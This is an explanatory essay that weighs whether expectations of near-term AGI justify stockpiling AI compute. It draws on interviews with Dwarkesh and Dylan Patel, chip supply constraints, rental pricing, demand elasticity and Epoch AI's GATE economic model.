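# Do Short AI Timelines Justify Stockpiling Compute?

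## What it means to buy compute ahead of AGI

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, why it was not buying more compute. Compute is the capacity to run calculations for AI, supplied by specialised chips in data centers. Amodei had just said he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in one to three years. Anthropic had described such systems as equal or superior to Nobel Prize winners in intellect and able to use the software that people use for digital work. That is one version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Yet Amodei had also been presenting Anthropic as more responsible than its competitors about how fast it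 added compute.

Patel argued that the market for a machine that does everything a Nobel laureate does would run to trillions of dollars, so a company that really expected such machines soon should want "as big a data center as you can get". Employers already pay people about $50 trillion a year in wages. If banks and drug companies were slow to adopt the machines, the machines could found their own companies or do research on better AI. He thought caution about buying compute was rational only for someone who expected AGI later.

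Dwarkesh Patel's point was that Amodei's restraint in buying compute makes no sense given what Amodei says about AGI. Patel was not forecasting AGI himself. In *Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks*, a later interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, he complained that listeners had taken him to be urging Amodei to gamble the company. So the question is whether a company should buy as much compute as it can now if timelines are short, with AGI arriving within about five years.

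### Chips, gigawatts, owners and tenants

Most AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. People often use "GPU" loosely for any AI chip, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves. The usual unit for counting AI chips is the H100, an Nvidia chip from the "Hopper" generation. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts total AI chip sales through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s.

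A company uses the chips for training, which makes a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to do work such as answering a paying customer. It can move much of its compute between the two. Amodei gave Patel a deliberately simplified example in which each gets half. In his account, the company first decides how much compute to get in total. Demand then determines how much of it customers use, and research gets the rest.

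The industry measures data centers in gigawatts of electrical power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100s, so a gigawatt of that mix of chips is equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. That ratio will keep rising because newer chips do more computation per watt. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates that building and equipping a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. Renting one costs perhaps $10 billion to $15 billion a year, a figure Amodei worked out in his head during his interview.

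That $50 billion is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The companies that do most of this spending often differ from the ones whose models are in the news. Hyperscalers, the companies that own and rent out very large data centers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, so asking why Anthropic does not "buy" more compute usually means asking why it does not sign more or larger rental contracts.

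Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller companies' models, served cloud customers, or powered the recommender systems that pick ads and posts for people's feeds.

### Why compute is an odd thing to stockpile

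Someone who expects the price of copper to rise can store copper and sell it later. A chip can also be stored, but customers pay for hours of computation, and an owner who leaves a chip idle in 2027 cannot run it at double speed in 2028 to make up for the lost hours.

Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to deploy if its owner spreads the costs of the chip, server, network, building and staff over five years. At 8,760 hours a year, a chip that sits idle for a year before AGI uses up about $12,000 of a $61,000 investment and earns nothing, while manufacturers release better chips. An owner who left the chip in its box would save the building and staff costs, but the money spent on hardware would still be tied up.

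A sensible stockpiler therefore keeps the chips in use until AGI arrives, for example by renting them out. In 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. Rent like that covers the cost of waiting. But if the owner leases the chips out for five years and AGI arrives in year three, the tenant gets the more valuable compute at the old price for the rest of the lease. Short leases let the owner take the chips back sooner, but leave the owner exposed if rental prices fall.

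A lab can also use spare compute hours to train models. Unlike unused hours, a trained model keeps its value, at least until a competitor releases a better one. In Amodei's simplified account, a lab that overestimates customer demand has more compute left for research, so the surplus is not a total loss. He also told Patel that each additional dollar of research compute brings less improvement than the one before.

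Despite these reasons to wait, a company that wants a large amount of compute on the day AGI arrives has to order it earlier, based on a forecast. The reason is lead time, the delay between committing money to compute and being able to use it. Amodei puts it at a year or two for building or reserving a data center. Dylan Patel thinks the building can go up in under a year, and that Amazon has done it in eight months. The plants that make the chips take two to three years to build.

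Lead time also makes it harder to say what counts as a stockpile. Stockpiling compute means buying or contracting for more than present demand needs, in the expectation that it will be worth more later. But when compute takes a year or two to arrive, every growing company orders more than its present customers need. A firm whose sales triple each year is doing ordinary planning when it orders enough for next year's customers. A stockpiler differs in expecting each unit of compute to rise in value, and nobody can tell from an order book whether a buyer expects that.

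### What a buyer can hold

A buyer can get hold of future compute in several ways, and they carry quite different risks.

A buyer who owns chips pays early, gets all the computing time they provide, and bears the whole loss if their value drops. The chips also need somewhere to run. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, as Epoch AI assumed, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If the gap is two quarters, the number falls to 12 million.

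A multi-year rental contract needs much less cash at the start than buying chips, but the obligation can be just as heavy. Dylan Patel says most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year deals. The newsletter post *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. A company with such a contract is in much the same position as one that bought chips with borrowed money. Its price is fixed for years, which helps if compute becomes scarce, but it has to pay in full even if the customers it expected don't come.

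These promises vary a good deal in how firm they are. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a small tracker's tally, lists $671.5 billion of signed contracts for Anthropic and marks $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. Even so, Anthropic can leave its three big minimum-spend deals if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. OpenAI, the largest buyer, has $730.4 billion on the same list, but most of it has no public cancellation terms, so outsiders do not know how firm it is. The tally takes contracts at face value, including sums that are only upper limits.

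Buyers can also reserve what compute requires before buying any compute. Dylan Patel says that a good part of Google's 2026 capital spending goes on deposits for turbines it will need in 2028 and 2029, and on data centers for 2027. Buyers can reserve factory output too. By his reconstruction, Nvidia placed large non-cancelable orders early with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. When Google later realized how much it needed and asked for more, TSMC could offer only an extra 5 to 10 percent for 2026.

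A turbine or a site with a power connection does not go out of date when Nvidia releases a new chip, and it costs far less than the computing hardware it will eventually support. But it provides no compute until that hardware is installed. *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (Sean, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, had contracts for 4.6 gigawatts of power in November 2026 but only about 1.7 gigawatts in operation. Treating announced gigawatts as working compute therefore greatly overstates how much compute is available.

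### The argument in five premises

Patel's challenge is quick to state, but the step from "AGI is near" to "buy everything you can" needs five things to be true:

1. **AGI comes soon.** For short timelines, that means within about five years.
2. **AGI makes each chip much more valuable.** The thought is that a chip able to do a skilled person's work should earn something closer to that person's salary.
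3. **Chips bought now keep enough of their value.** They have to be worth running when AGI arrives, in spite of their age and of newer competitors.
4. **The buyer survives if AGI, or the revenue from it, comes late.** This is the premise that Amodei disputed in his answer.
5. **The buyer keeps the gain.** Rivals with just as many chips could compete it away, or customers could take it in the form of low prices.

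Even if the claims about AGI and chips are all correct, the buyer could still be ruined. If a company runs out of money a year before AGI, its creditors will own its chips, even though it was right about their value.

How much each premise matters depends on what the buyer holds. How fast chips age matters little to a company that has reserved only land and power. A company leasing compute for two years needs AGI to arrive within that time, or it must renew at a price that may have risen.

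Buying compute early also requires sellers who have not concluded that AGI is near, or it won't be a bargain. If every chipmaker and cloud company were certain of imminent AGI, they would already charge for it. Dylan Patel thinks they have not reached that conclusion yet. In his view, only OpenAI and Anthropic currently see that a GPU becomes more valuable as models improve, others will come to see it, and buyers should commit before they do.

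### How much companies are already buying

Planned spending is very large, whether or not a theory of AGI motivates it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that for 2026, Amazon expects $220 billion of capex, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the combined total of up to $740 billion would pay for nearly 15 gigawatts if all of it went on finished AI data centers. But some of it prepares sites for later years, and Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

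Spending commitments for future years are larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count showing that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed $1.3 trillion to future leases and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. Some of the leases last 30 years, far longer than anyone expects to use a chip.

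Adding these figures together would count some spending twice. A commitment becomes capex or rent in the year the company pays it. When Anthropic rents from Amazon, its contract and Amazon's chip purchases pay for the same machines. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes that the $3 trillion also includes items unrelated to data centers, such as content deals, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

Much of this spending serves existing customers. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at AWS, its cloud business, rose 39.3 percent in the third quarter, to a yearly rate of $184 billion. In July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even $220 billion of capex would leave the company short of capacity for 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by October he was describing 2027 as "largely sold out"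 and a good part of 2028 as sold too. *Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026) put the backlog of signed orders at Google's cloud business at $514 billion by the summer. Jassy has a reason to call capacity scarce because he sells it, but the growth in sales is hard to dispute. A company with no opinion about AGI might therefore have built much of this capacity.

Still, "sold out" is hard to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic make up 89 percent of the contract value on AIStockWire's list. Their contracts with Amazon total $248 billion. A lab that books capacity for 2028 is acting on a forecast of demand from its own customers. Even if that forecast assumes AGI, Amazon sees an ordinary signed order. The labs are therefore making part of the bet on AGI through their contracts, and the cloud providers' capex figures don't show how much of the spending depends on that bet and how much serves current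 demand, such as a bank that wants help with its software this year.

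## Why AGI could make each chip worth much more

Patel's challenge works only if AGI makes each chip much more valuable. Whether it would depends on what sets the price of using a chip. In the March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel described two cases. If buyers could get as many of the newest chips as they wanted, nobody would pay more for an hour on an H100 than the same work costs on a newer chip, so the H100's rental price would fall with every generation. If chips are scarce, buyers can't all switch to newer ones, so they bid against each other for whatever exists, and the price depends on how much money a user can make with a chip.

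When chips are scarce, better software can make the same chip more valuable. Dylan Patel gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which needs less calculation per word than the older GPT-4, so an H100 running it produces more text per hour, and the text is better. He guesses that GPT-4's output could never have brought in more than some tens of billions of dollars, and that GPT-5.4's could bring in over $100 billion. He therefore thinks an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier.

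However, bidding sets the price near what a chip is worth to the last user who gets one, which can be far below what it is worth to the highest bidder. Suppose there are 100 chips, a bank would pay $30 an hour for each of ten, and other users would pay $3 for each of the rest. All 100 chips then rent for about $3, and the bank keeps the difference. AGI raises rents across the market only if there is enough valuable work to occupy nearly all the chips.

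### The $250,000 chip

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a July 2026 blog post, which he gave himself two hours to write, that if an H100 could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current pay for engineers. That was 15 times the spot price, the price of renting a chip at short notice without a long contract.

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, $250,000 is about $28.50 an hour. At that rate the chip would earn back its $61,000 cost ($1.40 an hour for five years) in roughly three months and bring in $1.25 million over the five years. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026), so $28.50 is about 10 times that rental price.

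This argument depends on one H100 being able to run one AI engineer. Dwarkesh Patel explained that ratio in the March interview by saying that an H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, which is also what some people estimate for the human brain. He rightly called such numbers "hand wave-y". The economist Pascual Restrepo cites a range of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for the brain in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). At the bottom of that range, an engineer needs ten H100s, so each chip earns a tenth as much, or $2.85 an hour, which is almost exactly what it already rents for. At the top, an engineer needs a thousand, and each earns less than three cents an hour.

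An AI that does an engineer's work need not use as much computation as a brain, so it would be more useful to count how many AI agents a given machine can serve. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, does this by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. But those are today's agents, and a model that could fully replace an engineer might need far more computation per task when it first appears and far less a year later.

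Patel's calculation is conservative about working hours because it credits a chip with only one engineer's annual output. A full-time engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, while a chip can run for all 8,760. An AI that worked at human speed around the clock would do the work of more than four engineers, worth about $125 an hour at the same pay. Under plausible assumptions about the software, an hour of chip time could therefore be worth anywhere from well below today's rental price to more than 40 times that price.

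Restrepo's paper contains a formal version of the argument. In his model, AGI means that computers can do every kind of work, at some cost in computation. A person who does a job saves the compute that the job would otherwise use, so employers pay no more than that compute is worth. When people and machines do the same work:

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

Patel in effect starts with today's wage and solves for the price of compute, but one can also do the reverse. If an H100 still rents for $2.74 an hour and can replace an engineer, then an engineer competing with it earns about $24,000 a year. The equation links the wage to the price of compute, but which of them changes depends on how many chips there are and how much work people want done.

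### Why supply may not catch up

Dwarkesh Patel expects chips to stay scarce for several years. By his account compute grows about threefold a year, which he breaks down as follows:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (factory capacity taken from other devices) ≈ 3

The last factor has to run out. Phones, PCs and AI chips compete for the same advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), estimates that AI takes just under 60 percent of the output of N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer process, in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. That would increase AI's share by more than 40 percent, but going from 86 percent to all of the output would add only another 16 percent, and could happen only once. If the other two factors stay the same and nothing replaces the third, growth drops from threefold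 a year to about 1.7-fold.

Diverting wafers from phones to GPUs would not help much without more memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would make about 700,000 extra Nvidia Rubin GPUs. Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory, which uses about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. A 10 percent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free only about 3 percent of the memory supply. TSMC also has no spare cleanroom space, so it has to construct buildings before it can install more machines.

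The factories depend on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Dylan Patel said in March that ASML could make about 70 a year and would reach a little over 100 by 2030. Making a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year takes about three and a half machines, which together cost $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs $50 billion.

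Given those numbers, one would expect somebody to pay for more machines. Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in an August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He estimated that $6 billion spent on chip factories supports a gigawatt of new compute every year, and that within five years those gigawatts would bring in over a trillion dollars of AI revenue. Dylan Patel agreed that supply would expand, but said the signal to expand takes years to reach suppliers such as Carl Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors. Giving Zeiss $10 billion would help only if every other supplier in the chain got similar funding. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028.

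Threefold growth is somewhat too high for the world. Patel takes the figure from the frontier labs, which have been taking a growing share of total compute. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Measured observers of the industry still see a good case for a shortage lasting through 2028, and that case does not depend on any theory about AGI.

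The rise in chip value would be temporary, so a stockpiler is betting on the years between the arrival of AGI and the return of cheap compute. Patel himself expects compute to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) groups compute with robots and factories as things an economy can make more of, unlike land or minerals. Korinek also writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that computers might get cheaper relative to housing, energy and food after AGI.

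### If AI labor becomes abundant

Patel gets $28.50 by valuing AI engineers at what human engineers earn now, when there are relatively few engineers. How far the price falls as the number of engineers grows depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by one percent. With an elasticity of one, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. If the number of chips tripled each year for two years, that amount would be spread over nine times as many chips, and the rent would drop from $28.50 an hour to about $3.20.

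The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities. In the last column, better software also lets each chip run three times as many engineers.

| Elasticity of demand | Hourly rent with 9 times the chips | Same, with 3 times the engineers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.35 | $0.12 |
| 1 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| 2 | $9.50 | $16.50 |
| 3 | $13.70 | $28.50 |

An owner who gets $3.20 an hour still makes a profit, and recovers the five-year cost in a little over two years. But an H100 earned almost that much in October 2026, so most of the windfall is gone.

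At $28.50 an hour, an H100-equivalent would cost about $250,000 a year to rent. About 16 million were running at the end of 2025, so customers would pay $4 trillion a year for all of them. If there were nine times as many, customers would have to pay $36 trillion a year to keep the rent at $28.50, compared with about $50 trillion for all the world's wages. Software engineering alone could not account for that much spending, but it could happen if AI did most of the world's work or if the economy became much larger.

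Dwarkesh Patel anticipated the objection and compared it to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so every newcomer takes someone else's job. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because more people means more specialization and invention. If the same holds for AI workers, the price of their labor, and of the chips they run on, should stay high. Patel concedes that AI workers might arrive in too large a number and too quickly for the pattern to hold.

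That concession matters a great deal. Commenters on his post pointed out that people take years to move and retrain, while a company can immediately copy an AI worker onto every chip it has. One added that AI workers, unlike immigrants, are not consumers. The second objection is weaker than it looks, since whoever collects the rent on the chips can spend it. But the difference in speed is real. The evidence on immigration comes from labor forces that grow by a few percent a year. An economy that could adjust to more engineers over decades may have no use for nine times as many within two years. Dylan Patel accepted in August that a million new software engineers would lower the price of one.

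Restrepo's model supports the optimists' case better than the immigration analogy does. In the long run, output in the model rises in proportion to compute, so each additional chip adds as much as the one before and chip prices do not fall. This result requires AI to be able to do all the work needed for economic growth, including physical work. If AI can do only some of that work, the rest limits growth, and each additional chip is worth less than the one before. The $250,000 figure, which Patel derived from an AI that can do one job, is therefore most defensible if AI can do every job.

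*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's assumptions to reflect an old observation in robotics that seeing, walking and handling objects, which people find easy, can take much more computation than mathematics. If these tasks need enough computation relative to the available compute, people could keep doing physical work for many years even in an economy with AGI. A commenter on Patel's post gave the example of drug development, where AI may design a drug in hours but the first patient still has to take it and wait. The same commenter guessed that an H100 might earn $250,000 a year at first and later $50,000. Even the lower figure, about $5.70 an hour, would repay the chip in about 15 months.

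Measured elasticities offer little support for stockpiling. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many AI models. It compares daily price changes among companies that serve the same model and estimates elasticities just above one. Part of that response is customers switching sellers, so total demand probably responds less. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the same marketplace, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though some models became so cheap that people found many new uses for them.

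These are short-run estimates for the AI of 2025. Over several years, companies can redesign their work around cheap AI, and a system that replaces a whole employee is a different product from one that answers questions. Long-run demand for AGI could easily have an elasticity of two or more. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it accounts for the difference between $3.20 and $9.50 an hour.

Newer chips also reduce what an older one can earn. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computation grew 2.6-fold. An existing H100 doesn't benefit from such hardware improvements. If total capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would be 21 times as large after two years. With an elasticity of one, an H100 would then earn about $1.35 an hour, slightly less than its hourly cost over five years.

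### Better software and cheaper models

Chips also become less scarce, in effect, when models need less computation to do the same job. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. How this affects the value of a chip depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of one, the value stays the same, because a chip that does three times the work gets a third of the price per unit of work. Above one, better software makes chips more valuable, as the last column of the table shows, because customers respond to cheaper AI by spending more on it.

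Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but customers kept moving to more capable models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant. This is good for chip owners, but it will last only as long as better models keep arriving and people have a use for them.

Efficiency gains do undercut Patel's prediction that expensive compute will price out popular uses of AI such as making short videos. Several readers replied that the computation needed for a video of a given quality is falling quickly. If compute becomes ten times as expensive but a video needs a tenth of the computation, the video costs the same as before.

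Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another source of cheap AI. Demirer and colleagues found them about 90 percent cheaper than closed models of similar measured intelligence, though they handled less than 30 percent of the tokens. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that customers with low-value tasks will switch to open-weight models, customers with high-value tasks will stay with premium models, and premium sellers will cut prices for customers in between.

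Such models also run on chips, so they threaten the labs' profits more than the value of chips. In the August interview, Dylan Patel said that anyone could rent a rack of Nvidia machines, download the Chinese open-weight model Kimi and earn more than the rack costs. A chip owner who can do that does not need to rent to a frontier lab. The risk for owners is that small models become good enough for most work and customers have no other AI work to spend the savings on.

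Patel recognizes that his forecast resembles a famous mistake. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade, because he expected a growing population to run short of them. Adjusted for inflation, all five fell in price as producers found more and users found substitutes. Patel answers that chip supply responds to demand much more slowly than mining does and that compute has fewer substitutes. He also notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

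The answer is reasonable for two or three years, since a new chip factory takes about that long to build. It gets weaker toward the end of a chip's life. Ehrlich lost his bet on metal prices partly because people learned to do more with less, and that happens far faster in AI than it ever did with copper or tin.

### Whether expensive chips favor the best models

Both Patels think expensive compute would push customers toward the best models. They cite the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. In March, Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of a $1 tariff on each of two apples, one priced at $2 and the other at $1. The tariff raises the prices to $3 and $2, so the better apple costs one and a half times as much as the other instead of twice as much.

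Dylan Patel then applied this to two Anthropic models, Opus and the smaller Sonnet. Suppose an H100 can produce a million tokens of Opus or two million of Sonnet in an hour, and its hourly price rises from $2 to $3. The compute for a million tokens then goes from $2 to $3 for Opus and from $1 to $1.50 for Sonnet. Opus still costs twice as much, and the gap in dollars grows from $1 to $1.50, so the difference does not narrow as Patel thought it would. The apple example works because the tariff adds the same amount to the price of each apple, whereas a larger model uses more chip time per token, so its cost rises by more.

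When two models need the same compute for a task, higher chip prices do push customers toward the better one. Suppose each model uses one chip-hour, and the labs add $3 for the better model and $1 for the other. With chips at $2 an hour, the customer pays $5 for the better model or $3 for the other. At $20 an hour, the prices are $23 and $21, and hardly anyone would accept worse work to save about 9%.

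Dwarkesh Patel's July post also makes a simpler argument that does not rely on Alchian and Allen. If a job takes the better model one chip-hour and the weaker model two, choosing the better model saves $2 when chips cost $2 an hour and $20 when they cost $20. Its maker can charge up to that much extra. But the advantage belongs to whichever model needs the least compute for the job, which is often a small model when the job is easy. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while customers who want translation or role-play mostly use much less capable ones.

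### Who keeps the gain

A chip that produces $250,000 worth of work may rent for less. One commenter on Patel's post objected mainly that the figure measures the value of the work, while the price depends on how customers, labs, chip owners and chip makers divide that value.

A megawatt powers about 900 H100-equivalents, so Patel's figure corresponds to $225 million per megawatt per year. Renting a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Dylan Patel said in August that Anthropic's annual revenue per megawatt had gone as high as $50 million. Labs were thus already earning several times what they paid for compute, though far less than the $225 million implied for human-level AI.

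He thinks customers get the largest share. He names Meta and the trading firm Jane Street, which he thinks make far more from the models than Anthropic and OpenAI earn by selling them. Competition between the labs helps keep it that way, because when two labs sell almost equally good AI engineers, neither can charge close to a human engineer's salary.

The labs' own share depends on how far ahead they are. Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year while its compute only tripled, its revenue per unit of compute would have to more than triple each year. If compute prices and the share of compute serving customers stayed the same, a lab with an 80 percent profit margin on inference would need a margin of about 94 percent a year later. He finds that hard to believe, and concludes that if the growth continues, much of the money will go into higher compute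 prices. By August, however, Dylan Patel was saying that Anthropic's monthly revenue gains had leveled off.

Some chip owners are already getting high prices. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also owns Colossus 2, $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia GPUs. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price for those chips. Dylan Patel thinks SpaceX could charge this much because it had built the data center before looking for a tenant. Most cloud companies need a signed customer before they can borrow the money to build, so they agree on a price while their bargaining position is weak. He expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027, or about $2.50 an hour for an H100-equivalent. He thinks the two leading labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to get 70 percent of the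 world's compute in 2028.

SpaceX's deal is the best evidence that holding uncommitted compute can be profitable. Few companies can do it, though, because the owner has to finance a finished data center with no promise of rent.

Chip and memory makers, further up the supply chain, can also raise their prices once they see what their customers earn. Dylan Patel says that memory companies have done so quickly and TSMC slowly, while ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on scarcity after automation, argues that owning a fixed stock of compute does not guarantee lasting rent, because the rent persists only while a limit on throughput binds. If that limit is EUV machines or memory wafers, the companies that control them can take much of the gain from anyone who still needs to buy.

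A company that owns its chips, or has a five-year lease at an old price, keeps the gain when chip rents rise. This is the best reason to buy before AGI, but the advantage covers only the chips the company already has. A lab that triples its compute every year added eight-ninths of its current compute in the past two years, and it has to pay the new price for whatever it adds next.

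## A model in which the world should spend trillions more

Dwarkesh Patel's $250,000 estimate is for a single chip. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole world economy. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is an economic model of how much the world should invest in AI if enough computation can eventually automate every task people are paid to do. With Epoch AI's default settings, the recommended investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion in capex for 2026, about 3 percent of that amount.

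### How the model works

GATE is built around a loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises the world's output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute.

The model measures compute in a way that includes the quality of the software:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Software that is twice as good is therefore worth as much as twice the chips. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Golub praised the model for capturing that difference. In the model, 30 percent of physical compute wears out each year by default.

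Expanding quickly is expensive because chip factories and their suppliers cannot keep up. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives a formula for the extra cost. With the default settings, adding 10 percent to the world's compute in a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and adding 100 percent costs ten times as much as normal. Money can also go into research on better chips and software, but doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10 percent.

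Some of the compute trains models. At first AI can do about 10 percent of tasks, and this share doesn't rise until training compute passes a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase adds roughly 15 percentage points. AI can do everything once effective training compute reaches about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> calculations, which is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Epoch AI based this requirement on researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, which compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. It allows for anything from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>.

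The rest of the compute runs AI workers:

AI workers on a task = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed to match one person

For the hardest tasks, matching one person takes 10<sup>24</sup> calculations a year. About 30 H100s could do that many, before any improvement in software.

Output then depends on labor and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

output = constant × labor<sup>0.65</sup> × capital<sup>0.35</sup>

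"Labor" here combines the work of people and AI on all tasks, and a shortage of work on one task holds back the rest. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labor for half of all tasks while capital stayed fixed. Output would double if the people already doing the other half kept doing it, and roughly triple if the people whose tasks were automated joined them. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks, output would rise tenfold even if nobody changed jobs. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last tasks, and getting it requires heavy investment beforehand.

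An imaginary planner decides how to divide the world's output each year:

output = consumption + investment in compute + AI research + investment in other capital

The planner tries to maximize the well-being that a typical household gets from consumption over all future years. For a household that consumes *c* in a given year, the formula is:

well-being = (*c*<sup>1−η</sup> − 1) ÷ (1 − η), with η = 1.45

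Because of η, an extra dollar adds less well-being as people get richer. Once consumption has doubled, it adds only 37 percent as much. The planner also discounts the future by 5 percent a year. Both settings favor consumption today over greater wealth later, yet the planner still puts almost a quarter of the world's output into AI in the first year.

### Why the figure is so large

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute much of the $25 trillion to wages. AI that could do every task would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that people earn from work. Spending more now makes such AI arrive sooner. Suppose it arrives one year earlier, and the extra year of AI labor is worth $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that extra year is worth $25 trillion today even if full automation is 14 years away.

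They cite an earlier version of the argument in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 report by Sevilla and colleagues. It puts wages at $60 trillion a year and argues that capturing even a fraction of them would justify investing trillions. For example, 5 percent of wages is $3 trillion a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, that income, if permanent, is worth $60 trillion if it starts now and about $37 trillion if it starts in ten years. Someone who saw only a one-in-ten chance of the income starting in ten years should still be willing to pay $3.7 trillion for it.

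The result is very sensitive to the discount rate. Investors in risky companies often want far more than 5 percent a year. At 15 percent, the same one-in-ten chance is worth about $0.5 trillion.

Wages are also only a rough guide to what the world would gain. If AI took over a job and the person who did it produced nothing else, the wage would just go to the AI's owner instead. The world gets richer if that person does other useful work, or if AI does far more work than people could. GATE includes both effects, and by default people in the model can change jobs instantly and at no cost.

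### What happens when the planner has doubts

Companies usually capture only part of the benefit of their research, because competitors learn from it. When Potlogea and Ho modeled this by making the planner treat a dollar of research spending as if it were ten cents, investment in 2025 barely changed.

That result offers limited reassurance, because the setting applies only to research. By default, the model starts with $100 billion a year of hardware research and $5 billion of software research, which is tiny next to $25 trillion. The planner still gets full credit for everything that AI workers produce. A company would have to share that value with its customers, so the test covers only a small part of what companies fail to capture.

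Potlogea and Ho then made the planner uncertain about how much AI could automate, with even odds that the limit was 30 percent of tasks or all of them. Together, the two changes cut first-year investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, which is more than $16 trillion.

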